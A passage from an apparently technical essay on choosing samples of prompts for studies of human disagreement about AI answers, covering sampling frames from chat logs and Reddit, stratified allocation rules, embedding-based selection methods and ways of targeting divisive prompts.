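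These shares change quickly. Writing fell from 36% of ChatGPT messages to the 24% in the table, while seeking information rose from 14%. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that multimedia requests grew to 7.8% of messages after OpenAI released a new image generator in April 2026. On Claude.ai, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations between November 2025 and February 2026, and Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) attributes part of the drop to school holidays. Anthropic found that personal use rises from about 35% on weekdays to nearly 50% at weekends, and that conversations about tax were eight times as common on 14 April as on an average day in May. A sample from a single week may therefore be unrepresentative.

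Frequency also depends on the unit sampled. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), an analysis of Australian conversations in WildChat, found that tutoring conversations averaged 3.13 turns and translation conversations 1.35. Sampling messages instead of conversations would therefore more than double the weight of tutoring relative to translation. Sampling conversations favours heavy users. A quarter of the people who donated their histories had 193 or more conversations and another quarter had 15 or fewer, so a person in the first group is at least 12 times as likely to supply a sampled conversation as a person in the second.

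Broad categories hide subjects that matter for values. As Roy Chowdhury and Garimella note, "practical guidance" covers questions about both symptoms and religious practice. When they clustered each country's conversations separately, religion formed a theme in Nigeria and Pakistan, translation between Urdu and English was the largest topic in Pakistan, and self-reflection was among the top five topics in Brazil. Religion did not form a cluster in India, perhaps because questions about it were too few or too scattered. The participants were paid online workers, two-thirds of them men, so the figures don't describe whole countries.

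*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) helps estimate how much of this traffic could reveal a normative dimension. The study used a language model to classify 700,000 Claude.ai conversations from one week in February 2025 by whether Claude's answers relied mainly on facts or required significant interpretation. The model classed 308,210 conversations, or 44.0%, as subjective. Human reviewers checked a sample and found these classifications 94% accurate.

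"Subjective" is a much broader category than "contested". In the subjective conversations, Claude most often expressed helpfulness (23.4%) and professionalism (22.9%), values over which raters may hardly differ. Users explicitly stated a value in 45.1% of the subjective conversations, or about a fifth of all conversations. Huang and colleagues found 3,307 different values in Claude's answers, and three-quarters of them occurred less than 0.04% of the time. Each of these rarer values has at most a one in three chance of appearing in a random sample of 1,000 subjective conversations. A frequency-weighted sample will therefore contain plenty of prompts that need judgement, but it will miss most of the less common values.

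### What a log leaves out

Reweighting a log can't add prompts that it doesn't contain. People who don't use an assistant leave no record of what they would ask it, and those who use one are unusual in some ways. For example, Anthropic reports that computer and mathematical occupations account for roughly 30% of Claude use but 4% of US employment. People who reach AI through WhatsApp or a search engine don't appear in ChatGPT's logs, and OpenAI excludes users under 18 from the adoption figures in *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026).

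Users also hold some questions back. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found that people begin with a narrow range of uses and only gradually bring up health and mental health, which may reflect growing trust. Among 449 long-term users in the donated histories, the share of conversations in which people mainly expressed feelings or reflections rose by 13.7 percentage points between their first three active months and their last three. The models also changed over this time, so trust may not be the whole explanation. Either way, a log of new users would underrepresent these subjects. Someone who learns that an assistant refuses questions about assisted dying may also stop asking them, and their absence from the log could be mistaken for lost interest.

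Serious cases are often too rare to appear in a random sample of user logs. If one message in 100,000 comes from someone deciding whether to report a relative for abuse, a random sample of 10,000 messages has about a 10% chance of including one. A study that weights prompts by their stakes might need dozens of these messages. Clio might not help, because it drops small clusters.

Filtering by language removes some kinds of prompt more than others. OpenAI reports that more than half of ChatGPT's active users now write mainly in a language other than English, yet researchers often keep only English conversations, as Vodrahalli and colleagues did. In the donated histories from India, an English-only filter would remove 11.4% of the conversations in which people asked ChatGPT to do a task and 31.3% of those in which they expressed themselves. These figures are approximate because the language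 detector makes mistakes on Hindi in Latin letters. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found little difference in language between the two kinds of conversation within a typical topic. Most of the gap arises because people discuss different topics in different languages, so the filter changes the mix of topics.

Finally, a log can't contain future uses, and it misses some present ones. OpenAI's public figures in *Signals individual data* (2026) exclude business accounts and its coding agent, Codex. Anthropic says chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI. A typical chat that produces a blog post has 13 exchanges, while a typical session with its coding agent, Claude Code, has a single human prompt. Raters may disagree about what an agent should do without asking, but a set of chat prompts gives them few chances to show it.

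### Asking people for prompts

Kirk and colleagues built PRISM by recruiting 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, to talk to language models about subjects they chose. Participants held three kinds of conversation. Unguided ones could be about anything and served as a baseline, values-guided ones were about topics related to the participant's values, and controversy-guided ones were about subjects on which people disagree. About 15% of the participants had never knowingly used a language model, so PRISM includes some of the people missing from user logs.

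Roughly two-thirds of PRISM is about values or controversy by design, so it will exaggerate the share of everyday disagreement that comes from values. The unguided conversations give some idea of the size of this exaggeration, although people doing a paid task may not ask what they would ask at home. Participants also had to think of the contentious subjects themselves. Abortion and gun rights come to mind easily, but participants may not have thought of whether an assistant should mention God to a grieving stranger. All of them were English-speaking online workers who took part in late 2023.

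### Using dilemmas from Reddit

Prompts can also come from sources other than conversations with AI. On Reddit's r/AmItheAsshole, people describe a conflict they have had and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. In *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas*, Nguyen, Lyall and colleagues (2022) collected 108,307 of these posts and looked for topics in the 102,998 written before 2020. They used latent Dirichlet allocation, which treats each topic as a set of word probabilities and each post as a mixture of topics, and got 70 clusters. Experts and crowdworkers checked and named the clusters, merging or discarding some, which left 47 topics that cover 94% of the posts. Communication and relationships were the most common topics, and most posts fitted a pair of topics, such as family and money, better than a single one.

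The 94% describes this forum, not moral life in general. The forum's rules allow only non-violent conflicts, so it contains many petty quarrels and few of the gravest cases. Each story comes from one of the parties, who may leave out whatever makes them look bad. Nguyen and colleagues also dropped posts with fewer than ten comments, which removed conflicts that drew little interest. Posters ask who was at fault, so a researcher has to rewrite a post before raters can judge what an AI should say about it.

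Unlike most logs, the forum has many people's verdicts on the same dilemma. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) selected 135 posts on 32 of the 47 topics, with 54,827 verdicts in total, or about 400 per post. They kept topics that were common and relevant to everyday life, and deliberately oversampled controversial posts, so their set doesn't represent even the forum. The forum's verdicts are also questionable as labels because Reddit users can read one another's comments before they judge, so their verdicts aren't independent. In the paper's experiment, 15.9% of participants changed their verdict or became less confident when they saw how divided Reddit users were, compared with 5.3% of a control group.

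A researcher could combine these frames, taking everyday requests from WildChat, contested subjects from PRISM and family disputes from Reddit, and writing the rare, serious cases herself. She would have to record where each prompt came from and which other frames could have supplied it. A quarrel about a wedding might appear in all three, so it has more chances of entering the sample than a request to fix a spreadsheet. The prompts she writes have no known inclusion probability, so they can help her find dimensions but not measure them.

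## How are prompts spread over topics, task types and embedding clusters?

Once a researcher has a frame, she must decide how many prompts to take from each part of it. If she draws at random from the whole frame, the number of prompts on a rare topic depends on chance. With stratified sampling, she fixes the number from each part, or stratum, in advance.

### Dividing 400 prompts among four topics

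Suppose the frame contains 100,000 prompts on four topics, with shares of 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%, and the researcher can use 400 of them. Proportional allocation gives each topic the same share of the 400 as it has of the frame, and equal allocation gives each topic 100 prompts. Square-root allocation gives each topic a number of prompts proportional to the square root of its share. The square roots are 0.775, 0.500, 0.316 and 0.224, which add up to 1.815, so the largest topic gets 400 × 0.775/1.815 = 171 prompts.

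The last column of the table gives the size of a dimension that appears only in prompts from the smallest topic and has a loading of 0.3 on each of them.

| Allocation | 60% topic | 25% topic | 10% topic | 5% topic | Size of the dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 240 | 100 | 40 | 20 | 1.8 |
| Square-root | 171 | 110 | 70 | 49 | 4.4 |
| Equal | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 9.0 |

If 100 raters judge all 400 prompts, the detection threshold is √(400/100) = 2. The dimension is therefore undetectable in the proportional sample but detectable in the other two.

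Survey statisticians face the same choice when they divide a sample among regions. *Chapter 3 Stratification*, an online text on sampling, explains that equal allocation guarantees minimum precision in every stratum but does poorly for national estimates. Proportional allocation always gives more accurate overall estimates than a simple random sample of the same size. Neyman allocation samples more from strata where the quantity of interest varies more, but the designer has to know what that quantity is. In *Optimizing a mixed allocation*, Rebecq and Merly-Alpa see an advantage in proportional allocation because it lets the designer stay "agnostic" about what the survey will estimate. Someone looking for unnamed dimensions has to be agnostic too, but proportional allocation favors large topics and hides differences that only small topics bring out.

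One argument for square-root allocation builds on work by Molefe and Clark in *Model-assisted optimal allocation for planned domains using composite estimation*. Their approach minimises a weighted sum of the squared errors for each area and for the overall estimate, with each area's weight equal to its population raised to a power q between 0 and 2. If we leave out the overall error and assume that all topics are equally varied, the best number of prompts for a topic is proportional to its size raised to the power q/2. Equal allocation then corresponds to q = 0 and proportional allocation to q = 2. Square-root allocation corresponds to q = 1, so it suits a researcher who thinks that an error about a topic matters in proportion to how common the topic is. Rules that use a power of stratum size are called power allocation, which Hidiroglou (2025) covers alongside Neyman's rule in *Sampling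 for business surveys at Statistics Canada*.

Descriptions of datasets often leave unclear how prompts were spread over topics. *PERSONA* (Castricato, Lile and colleagues, 2024) built a test set from PRISM's prompts and held out 868 that "uniformly cover the distribution of topics". This could mean an equal number of prompts from each topic or a number proportional to each topic's size.

### Recovering another weighting from the same sample

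Under equal allocation, a prompt from the largest topic has an inclusion probability of 100 in 60,000, or 1 in 600. For prompts from the other topics, the probabilities are 1 in 250, 1 in 100 and 1 in 50. Each sampled prompt therefore has an inverse-probability weight of 600, 250, 100 or 50, which is the number of prompts in the frame that it represents.

Suppose the researcher finds that raters split sharply on 10% of her prompts from the largest topic, and on 20%, 40% and 60% of those from the others. In her equal sample as a whole, they split on 32.5%. To estimate the figure for the frame, she adds up the weights of the divisive prompts and divides by the sum of all the weights:

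(10 × 600 + 20 × 250 + 40 × 100 + 60 × 50) / 100,000 = 18%

She can also estimate the result under other weightings, with a more general weight:

weight = how much the prompt should count / inclusion probability

If a prompt from the smallest topic should count ten times as much because more is at stake, its weight rises from 50 to 500 and the estimate becomes 31%. The original weights can also be used to calculate the size of a dimension. The dimension found only in the smallest topic has a weighted size of 100 × 0.09 × 50 = 450 over the whole frame, or 1.8 per 400 prompts. The proportional sample would have contained the same amount, but the researcher can now see the dimension and say how small it is in everyday use.

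Unequal weights reduce precision, because a few heavily weighted prompts dominate the estimate. A common approximation for the number of equally weighted prompts that would be just as informative is the square of the summed weights, divided by the sum of the squared weights. It assumes that prompts vary equally within every topic. For the 400 prompts it gives:

| Allocation | Worth when prompts count by frequency | Worth when topics count equally |
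|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 400 | 179 |
| Square-root | 349 | 322 |
| Equal | 230 | 400 |

A researcher who wants both to look for dimensions and to estimate their everyday importance loses little by using square-root allocation. All these calculations require every prompt to have a known, nonzero probability of being included.

### Grids with more cells than prompts

Prompts need to cover different task types as well as topics, because people may disagree about what an assistant should do as well as about the subject. One rater might accept an explanation of the arguments for euthanasia but object to a persuasive speech in favour of it. A sample made up entirely of questions would miss this difference. Castricato and colleagues removed prompts that had no question mark or fewer than five words. The first rule would exclude requests such as "Write a eulogy for my father."

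The number of cells grows quickly when topics are crossed with task types and other variables. A grid of 20 topics, 6 task types and 5 languages has 600 cells. With 400 prompts, at least 200 cells are empty, and filling each cell with ten prompts would require 6,000 prompts. Some combinations also rarely occur in practice, which was Brunswik's objection to factorial designs.

Partial crossing covers every pair of categories without covering every triple. The researcher numbers the topics from 0 to 19, the tasks from 0 to 5 and the languages from 0 to 4. For each combination of topic and task, she adds the two numbers, divides by 5 and uses the remainder as the language. This selects 120 of the 600 possible cells, where a cell is a combination of topic, task and language. Every topic appears with every task and in every language, and every task appears in every language with four different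 topics. Three prompts per cell use 360 of the 400 prompts, which leaves 40 for other uses.

If a difference shows up only in one combination of topic, task and language, this design has a one in five chance of including that combination. And since each pairing of topic and task appears in a single language, she can't tell whether an odd result for eulogies in Portuguese comes from the eulogies or from the Portuguese. Raters who read only Hindi and raters who read only Portuguese would also judge no prompts in common, so she would need to translate some of the prompts into all five languages to place both groups on the same dimension.

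A looser method sets a quota for each category and ignores the cells. *Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization* (Marozzo and Iannicelli, 2026) uses a version of this method to select a small subset of reviews. Language models first label every review by topic, sentiment and emotion, and the program sets a target for each label that matches its share of the full set. The program then goes through the reviews in order of relevance and accepts each one unless one of its labels has already reached its target. The selected reviews roughly match the full set's label shares, but they aren't a random sample. Because the program always selects the same reviews, it doesn't provide useful inclusion probabilities. A researcher who needs these probabilities can instead draw prompts at random within the quotas and estimate each prompt's chance of selection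 by simulating the draw many times.

She must also decide which raters judge which prompts. Castricato and colleagues paired prompts at random with their raters, 1,586 personas played by a language model. They worried that because people in PRISM had chosen their own topics, a model would learn to link each topic with the group that raised it most. Prompts should be assigned at random to human raters too. If religious raters get most of the prompts about religion, what looks like a difference between topics could be a difference between raters.

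### Choosing prompts in embedding space

A researcher without a list of topics can cluster the prompts by their embeddings. K-means, which Clio uses to group conversations, looks for the clusters that minimise the sum of squared distances between prompts and the centre of their cluster. The researcher can then treat the clusters as strata and apply any of the allocation rules. *PersonaEdit* (2026), a method for personalising language models, clusters a pool of 300 prompts and selects those nearest each cluster's centre, in proportion to the cluster's size. The selected prompts are clear, typical examples, but prompts at the edge of a cluster have no chance of selection. Drawing at random within each cluster avoids this.

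The same technique can choose answers. In *TaP* (2025), 65 language models answer each prompt, which would give raters 2,080 pairs of answers to compare. The program sorts the answers into five clusters and keeps one from each, which leaves ten pairs. It keeps the answer nearest the cluster's centre, except in the cluster that contains GPT-4's answer, where it keeps GPT-4's.

Other algorithms choose prompts without forming clusters. Greedy k-centre starts with one prompt and repeatedly adds the prompt farthest from those already chosen. The goal is to minimise the largest distance between any prompt in the pool and its nearest chosen prompt. Facility location maximises the total similarity between each prompt in the pool and its nearest chosen prompt, so a crowded region counts for more than an isolated prompt. A determinantal point process draws a random set of prompts, with probability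 proportional to the determinant of the table of similarities between them. For two prompts with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s². This is 0.19 for a pair with similarity 0.9 and 0.99 for a pair with similarity 0.1, so the process is about five times as likely to choose the dissimilar pair.

To compare these methods, imagine 100 prompts along a line instead of in hundreds of dimensions. Sixty requests to edit text are at position 0, 30 questions about travel at 4, nine about weddings at 6 and one about organ donation at 20. The researcher wants three prompts.

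K-means with three clusters puts the organ question in a cluster of its own and merges travel with weddings. If she takes one prompt from each cluster, the sample always includes the organ question. If she draws in proportion to cluster size, the numbers round to two, one and zero, and the organ question is never picked. Greedy k-centre, starting from an editing request, adds the organ question and then a prompt about weddings. Facility location, using total distance in place of similarity, picks editing, travel and weddings, because leaving one prompt 14 units away adds less to the total than leaving nine prompts 2 units away. The determinantal process includes the organ question about 20% of the time if similarity falls with distance d as exp(−d²/8), compared with 3% for a simple random sample.

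| Method | Tends to favour | Work to choose 10,000 prompts from 1.8 million |
|---|---|---|
| K-means with proportional draws | Common kinds of prompt | 18 billion distances in each round, with 10,000 clusters |
| Greedy k-centre | Outliers | 18 billion distances |
| Facility location | Typical prompts from crowded regions | 1.6 trillion similarities |
| Determinantal point process | Sets of dissimilar prompts | Grows with the cube of the pool in the standard exact method |

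Someone has to read the prompts that greedy k-centre picks, because an outlier could be a rare moral question or a page of pasted gibberish. The determinantal process is the slowest of the four methods, but it selects prompts at random, with inclusion probabilities that can be calculated. In the example, they are 1.6% for an editing request, 3.2% for a travel question, 9.5% for a wedding question and 20% for the organ question. A researcher can therefore favour variety when choosing prompts and still reweight the results afterwards. Greedy k-centre and facility location don't allow this unless she adds randomness.

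### How ImageReward chose 10,000 prompts

To train a reward model for images, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, used embeddings to select prompts for human judgement. They had 1.8 million prompts that people had written for an image generator, far more than they could pay annotators to label. They adapted vote-k, a method that Su, Kasai and colleagues (2022), in *Selective Annotation Makes Language Models Better Few-Shot Learners*, had designed for choosing worked examples to show a language model.

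Vote-k is designed to choose prompts that are both typical and varied. It links each prompt to the 150 prompts with the most similar embeddings. Every prompt that hasn't been chosen votes for its 150 neighbours. Its vote counts 1 if none of those neighbours has been chosen, 0.1 if one has, 0.01 if two have, and so on. The program picks the prompt with the highest total, recounts and repeats. A prompt in a crowded region starts with many votes, but once the program has picked a few prompts there, votes from that region count for very little. The full version chooses only a tenth of its examples this way, then uses a language model's confidence in its answers to choose the rest.

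Linking 1.8 million prompts in this way means comparing each with all the others, so Xu and colleagues split the pool into 100 sets and picked 100 prompts from each. This reduced comparisons about a hundredfold. It also limited variety, because the program discounts a prompt only if it has already picked something similar from the same set, so if the sets were alike, it could pick nearly the same prompt from every set.

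Annotators later sorted the 8,878 usable prompts into 12 categories. The people category had 3,360 prompts and arts had 2,407, together 65% of the total. Another 27% were about outdoor scenes, artefacts or animals, and the remaining seven categories shared 678 prompts. The researchers call this distribution "diverse yet representative". Coverage is far from equal, though it's impossible to tell how much the algorithm evened it out without knowing how the full pool divides among the categories.

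### Evidence that spreading prompts beats random choice

Marozzo and Iannicelli compared stratified with random selection on Amazon reviews, Tripadvisor hotel reviews and posts on X about the 2024 US election. A language model listed the topics in each full set of opinions and in each sample, and the researchers scored how well the lists matched (1 would be a perfect match). With samples of 20 opinions, the results were:

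| Source | Stratified | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 0.70–0.72 | 0.65 |
| Tripadvisor | 0.68–0.70 | 0.60 |
| X | 0.58–0.63 | 0.45 |

The gap narrowed only gradually as samples grew. It narrowed more clearly when the researchers compared a summary of the sample with a summary of all the opinions. With samples of five opinions, their best method beat random choice by 0.10 to 0.19 on a similarity scale that runs up to 1. With 20 opinions, the stratified methods were ahead by roughly 0.07 to 0.11.

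Some of this advantage may come from the length of the texts. The stratified methods favoured opinions that used many of the main topics' words, so their samples of 20 contained about 30% more text than the random ones. Stratifying by sentiment alone gave a topic coverage of 0.56, no better than the 0.57 for random choice, and adding topics raised it to 0.66. Topic coverage therefore improved only when the strata included topics. The study didn't measure how well a sample covers differences in values, and its results give no reason to assume that stratifying by topic would improve that coverage.

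The gain shrinks because a larger random sample is less likely to miss a topic. If a topic makes up 5% of prompts, a random sample of 20 has a 36% chance of missing it, while a random sample of 100 has a chance of less than 1%. Rarer topics need larger samples. If a topic makes up one prompt in a thousand, a random sample of 1,000 still has a 37% chance of missing it.

Su and colleagues also found that vote-k did better than random choice. On ten language tasks, a model scored an average of 5.8 points higher with vote-k when it had 18 examples to learn from, and 5.2 points higher when it had 100. On three of the tasks they also tried other methods with 100 examples. The average scores were 52.2 for random choice, 53.5 for facility location, 55.3 for a method that maximises variety alone and 58.4 for vote-k. However, vote-k had no advantage over random choice when the model saw randomly chosen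 examples from the 100 instead of those most similar to each question, or when they retrained models on the examples. The best way to choose prompts therefore depends on how they are used, and none of these experiments involved looking for dimensions of disagreement.

*PluriHarms* (2026) comes closer, because it concerns individual people's judgements of harm. A language model predicted how a person would rate a new prompt from some of that person's earlier ratings. With ratings of 10 or 20 prompts, the predictions were better when those prompts resembled the new one than when they were random. With 50 prompts there was no difference. This supports the idea that careful selection matters most in small samples, but *PluriHarms* tested prompts chosen for their similarity to a target, which is almost the opposite of spreading them out.

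### Topics and embeddings carry assumptions

Stratifying prompts requires deciding in advance which differences between them matter. If a taxonomy puts a question about a religious school and a question about revising for an exam under "education", equal allocation treats them as interchangeable. Embedding clusters don't need hand-written categories, but they still tend to group prompts by subject, because developers train embedding models mostly for tasks such as search, in which texts on the same subject should end up close together. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (2025), a study of how to model individual annotators, likewise says that choosing examples by similarity mainly ensures that they share words and topics.

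In *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026) used 11 datasets to measure how serious the problem is. People in these datasets had written their own opinions and voted on or rated other statements. For each person, the researchers took two statements and checked whether the one the person preferred had an embedding closer to that of the person's own text. It did 58% to 65% of the time across four widely used embedding models, compared with 50% for guessing.

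The researchers then had GPT-4o write two new statements for each of 875 opinions. One kept the opinion but changed the wording, while the other kept most of the wording and reversed the opinion. For example, one person had written that something should be legal because religion has no place in politics, and the reversed version said it should be illegal because religion does have a place. An ordinary embedding model gave this version a similarity of 0.87 to the original, compared with 0.82 for the paraphrase. Across the four models, the paraphrase got the higher similarity in 6% to 48% of the 875 cases. The figure was 8% for the model that Su and colleagues used for vote-k.

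These were deliberately hard cases, and they consist of opinions, which many prompts don't express. The results therefore apply more directly to choosing answers than to choosing prompts. A similar problem arises with prompts, though. The two funeral prompts, one with a priest's instructions and one with an employer's ban on time off, probably have similar embeddings. An algorithm that maximises variety would tend to keep only one of them, and the study would lose the contrast it needs to separate faith from authority.

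Blair and colleagues found two ways to improve accuracy. First, they retrained the best of the four models on artificial hard cases, which raised its accuracy from 48% to 80% on the 875 hard cases but only from 65% to 69% on real votes. Second, they left the model unchanged and used people's votes on each topic to learn which directions in the embedding matter. This raised accuracy to 78% on real votes and 81% on the hard cases. With this method, about 50 labelled comparisons per topic were enough to match the retrained model on real votes. Ordinary embeddings evidently contain information about people's views, but subject matter and wording obscure it.

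A researcher could therefore collect votes on a pilot set, learn the relevant directions and cluster the remaining prompts along them. The clusters would reflect the disagreements in the pilot, so a difference that didn't appear there could go undetected. She would also need separate votes for each topic, including topics she hadn't thought of.

### Stratifying by the preferences themselves

Researchers can also stratify prompts directly by what they are supposed to reveal, instead of by topic. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *STAGE* to train a model on 15 preferences, including accuracy, candour, creativity, balanced perspectives and ethical compliance. They pooled questions from ten public datasets, on subjects ranging from mathematics to mental health. For each question, a language model listed the preferences on which the question could distinguish a good chatbot from a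 bad one. They then sampled 20,000 questions so that each preference had about the same number.

This is sensible if the list of preferences is already settled. Random sampling would have produced mostly common kinds of question and perhaps very few that test the rarer preferences. They acknowledge that the balance is only as good as the language model's labels.

The method largely decides in advance which dimensions can be discovered. None of the 15 preferences is about faith or deference to authority, so prompts that bring out those differences would enter the sample only if they also tested something on the list. Equalising the counts also changes the sizes of the dimensions that do appear. Stratifying by topic assumes less, because a researcher can include "work" as a topic without knowing beforehand whether people differ over authority, ambition or loyalty to colleagues.

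### Overlapping strata and a random reserve

Every set of strata rests on assumptions. To avoid depending on a single set, a researcher can draw part of the sample from a grid of topics and tasks, part from clusters made with an ordinary embedding model, and part from clusters made with a model retrained to reflect opinions. Two prompts about funerals might share a grid cell and a cluster in the ordinary embedding but fall into different clusters in the retrained one. Combining sampling frames, such as WildChat and Reddit, similarly avoids depending on the assumptions of a single source.

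Overlapping draws make the weights slightly harder to calculate. If a prompt has a 1 in 50 chance of selection through its topic and an independent 1 in 200 chance through its cluster, its inclusion probability is 1 − (0.98 × 0.995), or about 1 in 40. The researcher has to work out both chances for every sampled prompt, including the chance from the draw that didn't select it.

Several embedding models may still share a blind spot, since developers train most of them for similar purposes. To help compensate, she can draw the 40 prompts left over from the partly crossed grid at random from the whole frame, ignoring topics, tasks and clusters. This gives every prompt in the frame some chance of selection, even if she picked the other 360 with an algorithm that always makes the same choices. The random draw can also reveal large gaps in her categories, though it will often miss small ones. If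 7% of the frame fits none of her topics, a random 40 will contain at least one such prompt about 95% of the time. For a gap of 1%, the chance is only about a third.

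## Should prompts be chosen because people are likely to disagree on them?

A sample can cover every topic and task type and still consist mostly of prompts on which people agree. One reason to find the divisive prompts in advance and label only those is that labels on the other prompts cost as much but reveal little about how people differ.

### What a unanimous prompt contributes

If a share p of raters picks the first of two answers, coded 1 and 0, the labels have a variance of p(1 − p). This is 0.25 for an even split, 0.09 for a 90/10 split and about 0.01 for a 99/1 split. A dimension can't explain more variance than a prompt's labels contain, so a prompt on which 99% of people agree can add at most one twenty-fifth as much explained variance as an evenly split one can.

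Choosing divisive prompts could therefore help a lot. Suppose 10% of the prompts in a frame divide people, spread equally over four unrelated dimensions, with loadings of 0.3 and a noise variance of 1 as before. A random sample of 400 prompts contains about ten for each dimension, so each dimension has a size of 0.9. With 100 raters the detection threshold is 2, so none of the four would be detected. If all 400 prompts were divisive, each dimension would have a size of 9, well above the threshold.

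Those prompts are hard to identify. An even split doesn't guarantee that a prompt has any loading, because raters who guess also split evenly.

### PluriHarms: aiming for the middle of a scale

*PluriHarms* built a set of prompts about harm around this idea. It started with 5,692 prompts from an existing safety benchmark and used the language model DeepSeek-V3 to write 11 versions of each, ranging from completely benign to unambiguously harmful. In one example from the model's instructions, the benign version is about how a pin tumbler lock works, the middle one is about opening basic locks with everyday items, and the harmful one is about picking a house lock quickly, quietly and without a trace.

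This produced 62,612 prompts. Two other models tagged each one with the harmful actions and effects it might involve and the values it touched on. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines candidate sets and keeps the better ones, then searched for 150 prompts that matched a target mix. The target spread actions, effects and values evenly, but put 64% of the prompts at the three middle levels of harm and 1% at each extreme. The researchers didn't use anyone's judgements to select the prompts, but assumed that people would disagree most about the middle of the scale.

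They then had 100 people in the United States rate all 150 prompts from 0 to 100, which filled every cell of the label matrix. The assigned harm level correlated at 0.59 with people's ratings, and ratings varied most at levels 0.4 to 0.8. The comparison with the extreme levels is weak because 1% of 150 prompts is only one or two. The researchers also didn't collect ratings for a random selection of prompts from the same pool, so it isn't clear how much disagreement the targeting added.

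Features of the prompts explained 27.3% of the variance in ratings. Prompts that involved harm to children, self-harm or crime got higher ratings, while those about psychological or social harm got lower ones. Raters' traits explained 2.3%, or 6.9% when the model included combinations of traits. People who had experienced more toxicity online or used social media more gave higher ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones.

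Most of this doesn't explain why people split on a particular prompt. A feature that raises everyone's rating equally only changes the prompt's average, and a trait that raises a person's ratings of every prompt reflects how strict that person is in general. Prompts have different loadings only if a trait matters more for some of them than for others. The researchers report 21 small but significant effects of this kind. For example, people who valued authority and power over universalism gave more weight to sexual content and less to harm to children, but each effect was below 0.04 standard deviations. With more than 800 possible pairings of traits and features, some of the weaker effects could easily be due to chance.

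Predictions for individual people are better evidence of consistent differences. When the language model GPT-4.1 was given the group's average ratings of 100 prompts, its predictions of a person's ratings of 50 other prompts were off by about 25 points. When it was given that person's own ratings of the 100 prompts instead, its predictions were off by about 20 points. Part of the improvement may come from learning how strictly the person rates. The researchers factor-analysed the participants' questionnaires but not their ratings of the prompts, so the number of dimensions these 150 prompts reveal is unknown.

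Some of the disagreement may be too unstable to reflect values. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, compared the same participants' ratings of very similar prompts in *PluriHarms*. On three pairs that they considered equivalent, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One participant gave 100 to one request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another. Excluding the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. Three pairs are not many, and a participant might have seen a real difference where the researchers saw none. Still, selecting prompts for high variance will also tend to select prompts on which people's answers are unstable.

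### Conflicts generated from a list of values

A researcher can also aim for disagreement by writing prompts in which two values conflict. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) did this in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*. They drew 150,000 random pairs from the 3,307 values that Huang and colleagues had found in Claude's answers. For each pair, a language model wrote a request that forces a trade-off, plus two versions in which the user clearly leans towards one of the values. In one scenario, a user with a board meeting in 30 minutes wants a paragraph promising that a move to cloud computing will halve IT costs, with no caveats. After removing failures and near-duplicates, the researchers had over 300,000 scenarios.

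Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered every scenario. Another model rated each answer on each of the two values, from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it). The disagreement score is the larger of the two values' standard deviations across the twelve models. More than 70,000 scenarios produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

Zhang and colleagues looked for faults in model specifications, the documents in which companies set out how their models should behave. They had three language models judge whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with OpenAI's specification. In a random sample of scenarios, a majority of judges flagged all five answers as non-compliant or ambiguous 1.1% of the time. The rate was 5.1% in scenarios where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly. It rose from 0.7% in the lowest range of disagreement to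 9.7% in the highest. The researchers argue that if five different answers all break the rules, the rules probably conflict. For instance, under the specification, models should assume that users have good intentions, but also avoid providing risky information.

The judges agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and in about 95% of the high-disagreement scenarios at least one answer passed. The increase is still large enough to make disagreement a useful sign of unclear rules. The study had no human raters, so it doesn't show whether disagreement is also a sign of prompts that divide people.

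The scenarios are also limited as a way to discover dimensions because the values they test come from a fixed list. No scenario was designed to test a value that Claude never expressed in the conversations that Huang and colleagues studied. Random pairing does help to separate the values on the list. Each appears in about 90 pairs, mostly with different partners, so two values are unlikely to be bundled together throughout, as faith and deference were in the funeral example. But random pairing also gives every listed value equal weight, however common it is in real use, so a value listed under 40 near-synonyms gets 40 times as many scenarios as one listed under a single name.

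### Predicting a split from the text

In *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) tested whether a program can predict disagreement from wording alone. They used three collections of online comments that people had rated for offensiveness, hatefulness or toxicity. They turned each comment into an embedding and trained small neural networks to predict either the variance of its ratings or their full distribution. On comments kept out of training, the predicted and actual variances correlated at roughly 0.3 to 0.45.

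Variance doesn't distinguish opposed camps from milder differences. On a scale from 0 to 4, ratings have the same variance if half the raters give 0 and half give 2 as they do if half give 1 and half give 3. A split between 1 and 3 puts raters on opposite sides of the midpoint, while a split between 0 and 2 puts nobody above it. To capture this, Zhang and Çöltekin propose an Opposition Index:

index = 2 × min(share of low ratings, share of high ratings) × (1 − share of middle ratings)

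If 0 and 1 count as low ratings and 3 and 4 as high ones, the index is 0 when raters split between ratings of 0 and 2, but 1 when they split between ratings of 1 and 3.

The programs could tell comments with no opposition from those with a moderate amount, but they predicted only about 0.4 for comments with an observed index near 1. Zhang and Çöltekin suggest that such comments were rare in the training data, that a few careless raters can inflate the index, and that some splits depend on who the raters are, which can't be inferred from the text. Having few raters probably also inflates some observed indexes, so some of the underestimation is not a mistake. For example, a comment that divides people 75/25 has a true index of 0.5, but four raters will split evenly on it 21% of the time, giving an observed index of 1.

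A researcher who kept only prompts with a predicted index above 0.5 could still lose many of the most divisive ones. Zhang and Çöltekin instead recommend assigning more raters to items that are likely to divide people and fewer to the rest.

### What five pilot labels throw away

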